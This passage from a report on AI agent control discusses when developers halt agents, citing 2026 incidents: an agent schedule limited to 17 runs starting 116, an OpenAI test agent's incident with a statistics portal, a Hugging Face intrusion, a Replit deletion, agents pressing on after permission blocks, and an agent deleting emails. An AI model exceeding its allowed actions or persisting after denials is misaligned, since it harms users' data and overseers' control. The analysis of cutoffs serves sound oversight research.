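| Halting does less harm than continuing | Yes. A halt would only have delayed a test | Yes, for the same reason |
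| Someone uses it | Not on 27 June, but on 5 July and again from 19 July | Yes, after the actions |

OpenAI's decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because stopping a test costs little. Suppose a needless halt wastes €5,000 of computing time and a break-in at another company costs €5 million. By the earlier cost formula, a halt is worthwhile if the probability of a break-in exceeds 0.1%. Withdrawing a public model costs far more, as the Fable 5 case showed, so a developer can justify stopping a test on much weaker evidence than withdrawing a model would require. But staff need a rule that sets this lower threshold. Like Knight Capital's employees in 2012, OpenAI's staff had a warning but no clear instruction to disconnect the system.

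### Other evidence from 2026

Cutoffs have also failed for ordinary users of coding agents. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents that users described in public, includes three in which a hard control broke. In one, a schedule limited to 17 runs started 116. The count of 116 comes from the user's logs, and a single researcher categorized all the incidents in the study.

Other cases are too poorly documented to show whether a safe stop occurred. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists a June incident, which became public in September, between an OpenAI agent under test and an Australian statistics portal. It records "unknown" for whether that incident had a safe stop, and no safe stop for the Hugging Face intrusion or the Replit deletion.

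The same paper cites an experiment in which a strict permission policy blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials. After a block, agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. This is another reason to cut an agent off after a few denials in a row.

Successes in real use are harder to document, because someone has to show that the blocked action would have done harm. Summer Yue's cutoff in February stopped her agent, but only after it had started deleting emails. Anthropic's classifier could provide better evidence, since every block should leave a record of an action that the model requested but no program carried out. If companies published how often such blocks occur and how many reviewers found justified, researchers could begin to estimate how often cutoffs work.
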